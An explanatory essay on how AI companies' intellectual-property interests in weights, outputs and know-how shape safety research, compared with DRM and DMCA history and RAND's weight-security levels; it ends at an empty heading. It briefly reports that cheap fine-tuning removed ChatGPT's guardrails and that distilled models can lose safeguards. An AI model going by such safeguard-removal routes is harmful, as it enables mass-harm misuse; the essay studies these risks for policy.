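# How commercial intellectual-property motives shape which AI safety problems get studied

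## What AI companies protect, and why that affects research

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, or depends on those companies for money, data or access. These companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models, which are commercial property. Preventing harm and preventing copying often call for the same measures, since security that stops a competitor from stealing a model also stops a terrorist group. Where the two aims differ, the commercial aim can affect which safety problems get staff, computing power and attention.

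Companies have a large commercial stake in protecting their leading models, because copying a finished model costs far less than developing one. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop by early 2026, and that cost had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

### What there is to copy

The central asset is the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but users reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service. A company also has an interest in the model's training data, its outputs (text, code or images) and its reasoning traces, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought. Algorithmic insights,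 the know-how for building better models, are the hardest asset to define. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that this know-how sits in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the teacher's developer, usually against its terms of service. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026), compares a reported $2 billion for developing OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reported $6 million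 for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that OpenAI alleges drew on its outputs. The comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because the GPT-5 figure covers a whole development programme and the R1 figure covers only the marginal cost of computing.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, can remove them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) cite research in which less than a dollar of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service removed ChatGPT's guardrails. A developer can close the account of a customer who does this, but it can do nothing about a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. This is why the theft of weights worries people whose main concern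 is catastrophic misuse, meaning the use of a model to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

### A patchwork of legal protection

No US statute creates a property right in an AI system as such, so companies rely on a combination of older laws. Copyright covers the copying of original human expression. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Contracts bind the people who agree to them. Companies rely less on patents because applicants have to disclose how their inventions work.

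Companies protect model weights mainly by keeping them secret. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practice guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, considers copyright in weights unlikely because a training process, not a human author, produces them. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely established such a copyright. The European Union has a separate right in databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* leaves it uncertain whether numbers that mean nothing to a human reader have the "systematic or methodical arrangement" required of a database. A company's ownership of its weights may also be open to challenge. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and under the argument in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model would itself be an infringement if its weights contained a copy, in the legal sense, of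 a protected book.

Outputs have even less protection. Text that a model writes on its own has no human author and so no copyright, which means developers have to rely on contracts to restrict its use. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade customers to use outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic and Google had similar bans in 2024. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns business users that some open-weight licences contain such bans too. Meta dropped its ban between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these terms. If a customer posts outputs online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger never agreed to the terms and so hasn't breached them. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended accounts under these terms,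 but none had sought damages or an injunction.

A reasoning trace is legally an output like any other, but companies typically hide the full trace from users, so they can at least argue that it is a trade secret. Rivals want traces because a record of how a strong model reaches an answer is good training material.

Whether distillation breaches trade secrecy is an open question. The law lets anyone buy a product and work out how it functions, and a competitor who pays for access to a model and studies its answers looks much like a reverse engineer. But the developer chose to release only the answers, and the customer agreed not to use them to build a rival. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on point, and found the nearest guidance in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants in that case used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a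 public insurance website. The appeals court held that although each quote was public, collecting them on a scale no human could manage might still be improper. The rule permitting reverse engineering is also under pressure. In *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue that the law could tolerate reverse engineering because it was slow and expensive, and that AI has made it quick and cheap.

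Trade secrecy also covers algorithmic insights in principle, but departing employees take those insights with them, and the former employer has to show that the new employer knowingly took the secret. Elon Musk's company xAI failed to show this in its case against OpenAI, and a federal judge in California dismissed the suit without leave to amend, as reported in Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Companies keep bringing such cases partly because they have few other rights, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

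Copyright may thinly protect how training data was selected or arranged, but companies otherwise rely on secrecy and contracts to protect the data. Distillation can get around the secrecy, because a teacher model that can reproduce its training data will pass some of it to any student model trained on its answers. This concern motivates *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

To get trade secret protection, an owner has to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and Chambers counts encryption, tiered access and monitoring for unauthorised extraction among them. Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures and less on "dubious contractual terms". A company with weak legal rights therefore needs people who can detect copying, conceal valuable outputs and secure model weights, and these skills overlap heavily with those needed for safety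 work.

### Five routes into a research agenda

Commercial motives can affect what researchers study through money and staff, access to models, permission to publish, legal risk, and the topics that workshops invite.

The plainest reason is money. Companies choose their researchers' projects, and safety research is hard to justify commercially because it has high upfront costs and rivals can use the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats such research as essentially a public good, which is the usual argument for government grants. A project that also protects the company's own model brings a private return, which probably makes it easier to fund. Outside researchers cannot easily do the neglected work themselves, because they lack the computing power and money to replicate what the companies do.

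Outside researchers' access limits what they can study. Leading companies run internal models more capable than anything they sell, and researchers using a closed-weight model see only what the interface returns. If they have a question about the model's internal workings, they must either leave it unstudied or investigate it in a weaker open-weight model and hope that the answer carries over.

People with inside access still need permission to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that commercial considerations often make it difficult for developers to share their risk assessments. They also describe research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. This safeguard is promising, but outsiders can hardly judge how well a company has applied it when the company says almost nothing about its data. Protecting know-how can also restrict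 research. The central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security framework is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people hold a complete insight, and they accept that the framework's upper levels would substantially restrict ordinary research practice.

Legal risk discourages research even when nobody sues. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms of use have this effect on good-faith research. For example, an academic might want to train a small model on a commercial model's answers to see whether the safeguards carry over. That experiment looks just like the conduct the terms forbid. A court might well side with the academic, but the company can close the account long before a court hears the case.

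Workshops matter because their participants write the lists of problems that funders and newcomers read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is one such list, compiled from interviews and an expert workshop that together involved more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. Hardware enclaves that shield weights and other components while a model runs ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and according to the disclosure statement, several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND had independent reviewers check for this commercial influence. The paper shows how directly an interested party can contribute to a published agenda, but its ranking is weak evidence of distortion.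 A panel with no commercial ties would probably also want weights kept safe, and auditing of AI companies, which few companies would choose for commercial reasons, ranked seventh.

### Private loss and external harm

Economists have a standard account of why companies spend too little on preventing harm to others, and it applies to AI security with little change. When a model is stolen, the developer suffers a private loss of sales and of its lead over rivals. The theft may also cause external harm to everyone else if the thief or a later buyer uses the model for an attack. A company that considers only its private loss will spend too little on security. Gekker and colleagues make this point about defences against the most capable states, where each extra layer costs much more than the last while the benefit spreads across society.

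In an example with invented figures, a defence costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and cause $20 billion of harm to others.

| | Company | Society, company included |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the theft happens | $2 billion | $22 billion |
| Value of cutting the chance by 5 points | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Value minus the $300 million cost | –$200 million | +$800 million |

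The company does not buy the defence, although society would gain $800 million from it. Let *d* be the cut in probability, *P* the private loss, *E* the external harm and *c* the cost of the defence. The company buys when *dP* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *d*(*P* + *E*) is greater than *c*. With these figures, the company would not buy a defence priced between $100 million and $1.1 billion, even though society would benefit. It would buy this one if it received a subsidy of a little over $200 million, or if legal liability raised its own loss above $6 billion.

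The calculation overstates the loss to society by counting every dollar the company loses, because a cheap copy may benefit the rival and its customers. This makes no difference here because the external part alone is worth $1 billion. Executives may also care about catastrophe for its own sake and spend more than the accounts justify. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though Bengio and colleagues see limited evidence so far on how effective these measures are in the long term. The argument describes a pressure that some companies will resist.

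Changing the terms of the sum gives three cases.

In the case labelled *shared but underfunded work* in the table, a defence benefits both the company and the public, but the company pays for it only as far as the company itself benefits. Security against the best-equipped states is the obvious candidate.

*Company-only work* is what remains when *E* is close to zero. If a rival distils a model's skill at writing advertisements, the developer loses customers but nobody is in more danger. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) acknowledges the safety concerns but analyses the market problem. One remedy it proposes, for a developer that cannot reliably detect distillation, is to distil its own model and sell the cheaper version. This may benefit both the developer and users, but it does nothing to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Companies will fund this kind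 of work without outside help. The risk for safety is that it draws researchers away from safety problems while being labelled safety research.

*Protection that weakens oversight* does additional harm. Hiding reasoning traces keeps them from rivals, but also from outside researchers who want to check how a model reached its answer. Secrecy about training data can protect a trade secret, but it can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn companies that disclosures required for safety or oversight may conflict with trade secret protection. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that such a measure costs $50 million. The company adopts it and gains a net $50 million. Society gains a net $1.05 billion before counting the lost oversight, so the measure does net harm only if that loss adds more than $1.05 billion in expected harm. That could happen, but it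 has to be shown in each case, and concealment that protects a truly dangerous model may be justified.

### Two readings of the same work

Developers and their allies hold that protecting models is safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief* on adversarial distillation (2026) that a copied model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards. For instance, a model trained on a strong coding model's outputs may acquire its coding skill but little of its tendency to refuse to write attack tools. Anthropic added a national-security argument in February 2026, when it accused Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models and said the practice undermined US export controls. On this view, a company's profit motive is fortunate because it pays for defences that the public needs anyway.

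Sceptics say that AI companies use safety to justify ordinary commercial protection. Henderson and Lemley say that the companies' terms serve "less noble ends" as well as preventing misuse: having trained on other people's content, the companies want to stop others from doing the same to them. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft if nobody owns the outputs. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, so the practice is not confined to foreign adversaries. Even people who argue for protection on security grounds tend to give commercial reasons too. A bipartisan bill of October 2026 would have the US government write guidance against distillation attacks, and one of its sponsors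 told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

Mixed motives do not refute the safety argument, because restrictions that protect revenue can also prevent misuse. Henderson and Lemley want legislators, not companies, to decide which uses to forbid, but they concede that weak terms leave developers with fewer tools against harmful misuse. A better objection is that the industry classifies distillation by whether the developer permitted it, even though a licensed student model can lack safeguards and an unlicensed one can be harmless. In the Forum's brief, distillation counts as authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive licence, and adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms. The brief's list of capabilities at risk ranges from science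 and coding to general reasoning, which covers nearly everything that makes a model worth paying for.

The same difficulty affects how researchers judge a defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) frames the goal as protecting intellectual property and warns that a defence tested against no clearly specified attacker gives owners and policymakers false assurance. A test built around the owner's interest measures whether the student model became a worse competitor. To prevent catastrophic misuse, researchers need to measure whether the student can still help with the few things that could kill large numbers of people.

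## How copy protection steered computer security research

Record labels and film studios went through an earlier version of this conflict. From the late 1990s, anyone with a computer could copy a song perfectly and send it to strangers at almost no cost. The industry responded with digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit what buyers can do with digital works. Somebody had to invent and test these locks, so the industry's commercial problem became a subject for computer security research. A new law against breaking the locks also helped the industry, but it created legal risk for the researchers best placed to find flaws in them.

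### What section 1201 forbids

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly to carry out an international copyright treaty. Section 1201 of the Act, the main American anti-circumvention law, contains two bans. The first forbids circumventing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. The second forbids making or distributing tools for circumventing locks on either access or copying. Offenders face civil penalties and in some cases criminal ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out in *Unintended Consequences* that the first ban applies even to people with a legitimate reason for opening the lock.

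Security researchers usually have to disable part of a copy protection system to find out whether it endangers the computer it runs on, and a detailed enough paper about how they did so might count as a circumvention tool.

Congress wrote exceptions for security testing, encryption research and reverse engineering, but critics thought them too narrow to be of much use. In *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007) point out that the security testing exception defines testing as accessing a computer, computer system or network, and a music CD is arguably none of these. Congress added the exception to satisfy firewall developers who wanted to test their own products. It is also better suited to work done for the benefit of the computer's owner, whereas an academic who finds a dangerous flaw wants to warn everybody. One federal court read the exception as requiring the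 copyright holder's permission. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the court misread the statute, which requires permission from the computer's owner or operator.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls. These exemptions don't lift the separate ban on circumvention tools. An exemption granted in 2000 let Seth Finkelstein, who studied web-filtering software, decrypt a company's list of blocked sites. According to EFF, he still could not share the programs he used, so other people could not easily check his findings.

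Researchers would probably have won many of the cases they feared. The Justice Department told a court in 2001 that the DMCA "simply does not apply" to scientists studying access controls, and an appeals court later required some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Mulligan and Perzanowski worried about the cost of defending such a case to the end, and thought the threat of litigation was enough to change what researchers studied, even when the legal claim was weak.

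### The music industry's public challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of music-industry companies that wanted players to reject pirated files. One of its methods was an audio watermark, a small change to the sound that a listener cannot hear but a player can detect. In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to defeat six of its technologies, four of them watermarks, within about three weeks.

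Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up the challenge with colleagues. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that for each watermark, SDMI supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Participants had to strip the mark from the second song without spoiling its sound. An automatic checker told them only whether each attempt had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how any of the watermarks worked.

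Having the same song with and without the mark helped the team a great deal. For one technology, the team measured how the watermark had changed each frequency over time, then reversed that change in the other song. This worked before anyone on the team understood the scheme. On closer study, the team found pairs of faint echoes whose delays kept changing, and then found a patent that appeared to describe the same method. Using a detail from the patent, it worked out that the delays changed about 50 times a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. Another watermark appeared to depend on bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz, which the team removed with a filter. For the remaining two, it filled in gaps in the frequencies, or stretched and squeezed the music's timing by less than a thousandth of a second. SDMI's checker accepted an attack on each of the four technologies.

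The results had limits. People disputed whether the attacks had damaged the sound more than expert listeners would tolerate. The team could not properly test the two technologies that were not watermarks, because the checker for one was broken and SDMI supplied no music for the other. The watermarks would also have faced stronger attacks from real pirates, who could take a player apart and would be unlikely to obey a rule that the files could be used only during those three weeks.

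SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful entrants who promised never to discuss their findings. Felten's team gave up the money so it could publish, and reviewers for a workshop in Pittsburgh recommended its paper. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported that a lawyer for SDMI sent Felten a letter on 9 April 2001, warning that disclosure went beyond the challenge agreement and "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA. SDMI also sent the letter to the researchers' employers and the workshop's organisers. On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the workshop in a statement titled *Reading Between the Lines* that the team would not present its paper.

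The researchers then asked a federal court to declare their work lawful, and they presented the paper at another conference that August. The case ended without a ruling on whether the work was lawful. According to Felten and Halderman (2005), the court dismissed it after the record companies' trade association said it had no intention of suing.

The threat failed to suppress the paper. A website had posted it in full, and it was formally published about four months late. The threat may have had more effect on what people did next. EFF reports that at least one member of the team gave up this line of research, and that the workshop held its next meeting outside the United States.

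### The Sony BMG rootkit

By 2005 record labels were putting copy-protection software on music CDs. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, used two systems from outside suppliers: XCP on more than 4.7 million discs and MediaMax on over 20 million. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* calls the goals of such systems "purely economic". The software could make it harder for a buyer to copy a disc for a friend or move its songs to an iPod, and a label might hope to charge for some of those uses. It could not keep music off file-sharing networks, because a single unprotected copy was enough to supply the whole world.

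When a buyer put an XCP disc into a Windows computer, Windows automatically ran a program from the disc. If the buyer accepted the licence, this program installed software that blocked other programs from reading the music. XCP also installed a rootkit, apparently to make the blocking software harder to remove. A rootkit hides files and running programs from the computer's user, and this one hid any file whose name began with a certain short code. An attacker could therefore hide a malicious program just by renaming it, and such programs were spreading online within days of the rootkit's discovery. MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed software before showing the licence and left some of it behind even when the buyer refused. After complaints, the suppliers released removal tools that let any web page run programs on the computer.

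In 2003 J. Alex Halderman, a doctoral student at Princeton, showed that holding down the shift key kept MediaMax, a copy-protection program for CDs, from loading. Its maker threatened to sue him before backing down. In 2005 Halderman and Edward Felten learned of problems with XCP, another such program, almost a month before the public did. They spent that time discussing section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with their own lawyers and the university's.

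F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, privately warned Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October, but Mulligan and Perzanowski found that the label took no discernible action. On 31 October the engineer Mark Russinovich, who had found the rootkit on his own computer, described it on his blog. EFF says he was apparently unaware of the legal risk. In mid-November Sony BMG announced a recall and promised not to bring DMCA claims against legitimate research on its copy protection.

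The delay at Princeton is among the best-documented effects of section 1201 on research, although the account comes from people with a stake in it. Felten and Halderman described it in a request for an exemption, and Mulligan and Perzanowski had been their lawyers. Felten and Halderman wrote that they knew of "problems", which may or may not have included the rootkit itself. The law was also not the only reason the public heard so late, since Sony BMG had F-Secure's warning for almost four weeks and could have told its customers. Still, Felten and Halderman could have warned the public while as many as two million people had the software on their machines, and they gave the DMCA as their reason for holding back.

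### A slow series of exemptions

Security researchers had asked in 2003 for an exemption that would have helped them study copy protection like XCP, but the Copyright Office refused. Felten and Halderman asked again a month after the rootkit became public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the Librarian of Congress this time granted an exemption for testing or correcting security flaws, but only in works on compact discs.

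In the next round of exemption requests, Halderman argued that the most serious flaws since 2006 had come from copy protection on video games, which security researchers had not adequately studied, according to Techdirt's *Security Researchers Shouldn't Face DMCA Liability While Protecting Users From Faulty DRM* (2009). If he was right, researchers had legal cover to study an older product and largely left the current one alone. This is consistent with the law having affected their choice of topics, but Halderman was asking for a wider exemption, and researchers may have had other reasons too for not studying game copy protection.

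| Round | Outcome for security research |
|---|---|
| 2003 | No exemption |
| 2006 | Compact discs |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers |
| 2012 | No exemption |
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some medical devices |
| 2018 | No limit by type of device |
| 2021 | Researchers no longer lose the exemption by breaking another law |

The 2015 change followed a request for a general exemption for security research. A comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2016) cites the cryptographer Matthew Green's evidence on the variety of devices that now had such locks. After the exemption was granted, researchers had to wait a year before using it on anything except voting machines. The 2021 version is much broader than the one for compact discs, but it expires after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it, and it gives no protection against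 other laws. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to extend the exemption to research on AI systems.

### What the industry's money encouraged

Commercial demand also drew researchers towards subjects such as watermarking. In 1997 Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon published an influential way of watermarking pictures, sound and video. They spread the mark thinly over the parts of a work that people notice most, so that removing it would spoil the work. An owner could also put a different mark in each buyer's copy and trace a leak to its source.

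Another subject was code obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. DRM needs this because the customer's player has to contain the key that unlocks the music or film. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues proposed a way to hide a key inside large tables of numbers, and the title of their paper named DRM as the application. At the same workshop, Felten and two co-authors showed how to extract the key by introducing errors into the calculation. Boaz Barak and colleagues had already proved a more basic limit in 2001, that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it.

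The most ambitious idea was trusted hardware, a chip in the computer that records which software has started and signs a report for a distant server. A film company's server could then release the key to decrypt a film only to machines running a player it approved. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote in 2003 that DRM had been the original motivation for this "trusted computing". He objected that it moved control of a computer from its owner to the companies that supplied the software and the films, which could use that control to lock customers in or delete documents remotely.

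From 2001 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, held a workshop on DRM. Its speakers included critics of copy protection. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued there that copy protection could not stop file sharing, and Halderman presented an evaluation of the locks on music CDs. Some critics also received public money, through a National Science Foundation fellowship that helped fund the Sony BMG study.

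These examples show that copy protection produced a body of research, but not what research it displaced. Some watermarking specialists were experts in signal processing, and without DRM they might have worked on video compression rather than computer security. Counting DRM papers would not settle the question either, because many of them were about breaking copy protection.

Several of the results turned out to have other uses. The security chips made for trusted computing now protect the keys that encrypt laptop disks, and later hardware lets a cloud customer run a program that the cloud company cannot read. Cryptographers have used a weaker form of obfuscation, which Barak's proof does not rule out, to build many kinds of encryption.

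Security economics, the study of how incentives cause security failures, developed in the same years and offered a good explanation of the DRM failures. Anderson's founding 2001 paper compared cash machine fraud in different countries. In Britain, customers who disputed a withdrawal had to prove that the bank was wrong, and British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud. American banks, which had to prove that the customer was wrong, spent less on security but used the money better because they bore the losses.

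Halderman and Felten applied similar reasoning to Sony BMG. The copy-protection supplier was a small start-up with little reputation to lose, so it would accept security risks that a large record label would have rejected. It also gained from every computer its software reached, because a large installed base made its system more attractive to other labels. The label could not easily see what the supplier had done, and people who bought the discs knew even less. Halderman and Felten concluded that copy protection often works by undermining customers' understanding and control of their computers, which are also their best defence against attackers.

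### How much research the law prevented

For years, the argument that section 1201 deterred research relied on stories like these, and EFF collected many more. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, found a major flaw in an Intel system for encrypting video but did not publish the details because he feared prosecution when he traveled to the United States. Hewlett-Packard threatened a group that had published a flaw in its operating system, then withdrew the threat after press coverage. Many of these accounts come from the researchers themselves, and there is little reason to doubt them. But an advocacy group selected them, and they leave out researchers who worked undisturbed. Software companies made the same point when they opposed a wider exemption before the 2015 decision.

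*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 110 people who look for security flaws. About half had feared legal action over their work, 22% had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court. One respondent had kept quiet about a flaw for a decade. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them decide against studying a particular target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with that statement as with similar ones about practical obstacles, such as lack of time or computing power.

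I would expect these figures to overstate the problem somewhat.

Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them away from a target, so the answers are a little inconsistent. The questions covered every kind of legal risk and product, so the 38% is not an estimate of section 1201's effect on DRM research.

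Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, and four of those wanted editorial control over the published report. Among the 53 companies whose answers or silence could be compared, academics got permission from 13 of 33 and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Mentioning the DMCA in the request made no statistically significant difference. During recruitment for the study, three researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies, some of which helped fund their projects.

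More recent evidence suggests that section 1201 is now a smaller part of the problem. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 American and British researchers who had dealt with legal risk, some of whom had abandoned projects or withheld findings. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that the interviewees named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, followed by the main US computer-crime law and then the DMCA. Because Park and Thomas sought out people who had faced legal risk, their study can show how deterrence works but not how common it is.

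The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. Legal risk delayed some important findings and discouraged a substantial minority of researchers from studying particular targets, but most of those surveyed did not report being discouraged. Some people persisted because of the conflict. Halderman received a legal threat in 2003, was studying Sony BMG's discs two years later, and was still seeking exemptions in 2009.

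### Songs and models

AI companies have some of the same power over outside testing that the record industry had. SDMI chose what entrants could examine and for how long, and it offered to pay for their silence. A company that offers a closed-weight model also decides what outsiders can see and on what terms. Contracts probably matter more for AI than section 1201, which protects copyrighted works, because model weights may not be copyrightable.

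The technical comparison is weaker. A record label had to give its customers the song, the lock and the key together, and the lock had to hold on a machine the customer controlled. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can protect the weights in ways that no record label could protect a CD. Open-weight models are closer to CDs in this respect. Distillation is roughly like recording a song, since anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, just as anyone who can hear a song can record it. But a recording contains the whole song, while a student model usually imitates its teacher imperfectly.

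Delaying theft is more useful for AI models than for songs. One leaked copy of a song was enough to defeat copy protection, because anybody could play it. Published model weights would spread the same way, but the largest models need expensive hardware to run, and a government that stole the weights might keep them to itself. Delaying theft by a year could give other people time to prepare for what the model can do.

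The most important difference between copying music and copying AI models is who suffers from it. An illegal copy of a song could cost its owners a sale, but it did not help anyone hurt a stranger. In the Sony BMG case, the copy protection itself endangered third parties. Felten and Halderman cite an estimate that the discs had reached some 500,000 networks, including military and government ones. A copied AI model may help its new holder attack people who never dealt with the developer. Copy protection on a dangerous model can therefore have a public value that copy protection on music never had.

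The same difference affects what researchers should publish. Felten's team could describe its attacks in full at little risk to anyone except the music industry. Full instructions for removing a capable model's safeguards might help someone cause mass harm, so the case for withholding details is stronger, even if the case for allowing the tests is just as good. Security researchers often tell the company about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period. Without a deadline, the public depends on the company to act, and Sony BMG did not act on F-Secure's private warning until Russinovich made the problem public.

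## Securing weights and know-how against theft

Commercial and public interests align most closely on protecting model weights from theft, because the same defences keep out rivals, terrorist groups and hostile governments. The interests diverge on how strong the defences should be and how much a company should hide from its own staff.

### Five levels of security

Developers and policy researchers often describe weight security using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts are arranged), which the weights may reveal. In 2024 RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also practical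 to defend because they fill terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to spot, and because most employees can do their work without being able to copy them.

RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. They include hacking, bribery, blackmail, the armed seizure of a building, and copying a model through its outputs. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real organisations. A company that defends well against one method is still exposed to the others.

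RAND then ranked attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level (SL) to match each rank.

| Level | Largest operation it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
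| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million and a state's help | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

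Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 a company gives fewer people access to the weights, and those people work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of trusting ordinary software, which significantly reduces productivity and convenience. At SL5 it keeps all weights except those customers are using on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

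The higher security levels have weaker support than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement is hard to settle by studying past thefts, because most of the advanced attacks known to the national security experts had never become public.

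### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco, and kept the same nine categories and five ranks of attacker. They carried over 38 attack methods from the earlier framework and added six. Most of the new methods rely on people's ability to see, hear and remember an idea. For example, an outsider might draw it out of an employee in conversation or learn it from someone who has left the company.

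A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not its know-how. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that workshop participants thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call. They worried more about human contact than about hacking, and they rated several methods of theft as feasible even for the weakest attackers because those methods depend on careless staff and poor procedures.

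Stolen know-how is useful to fewer thieves than stolen weights, but it can be useful for longer. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, while a stolen training method helps only those with enough chips, data and engineers to use it. They can, however, apply it to every later model they train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a government short of chips has a strong reason to steal such methods.

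A company would have to change more to meet the higher of the five insight security levels (ISLs). ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond good practice, including an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3 the company sets up formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement, and uses software to look for unusual staff behaviour. At ISL4 it restricts foreign travel, reviews employees' publications and social media posts, and requires them to report certain relationships. At ISL5 it forbids remote work on protected ideas and may house researchers on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

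Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable limits on daily work from ISL3 upwards. Separating people is especially disruptive in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against capable states and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. Under the framework, each company makes that decision for itself, and it might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

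### How Anthropic's commitment changed

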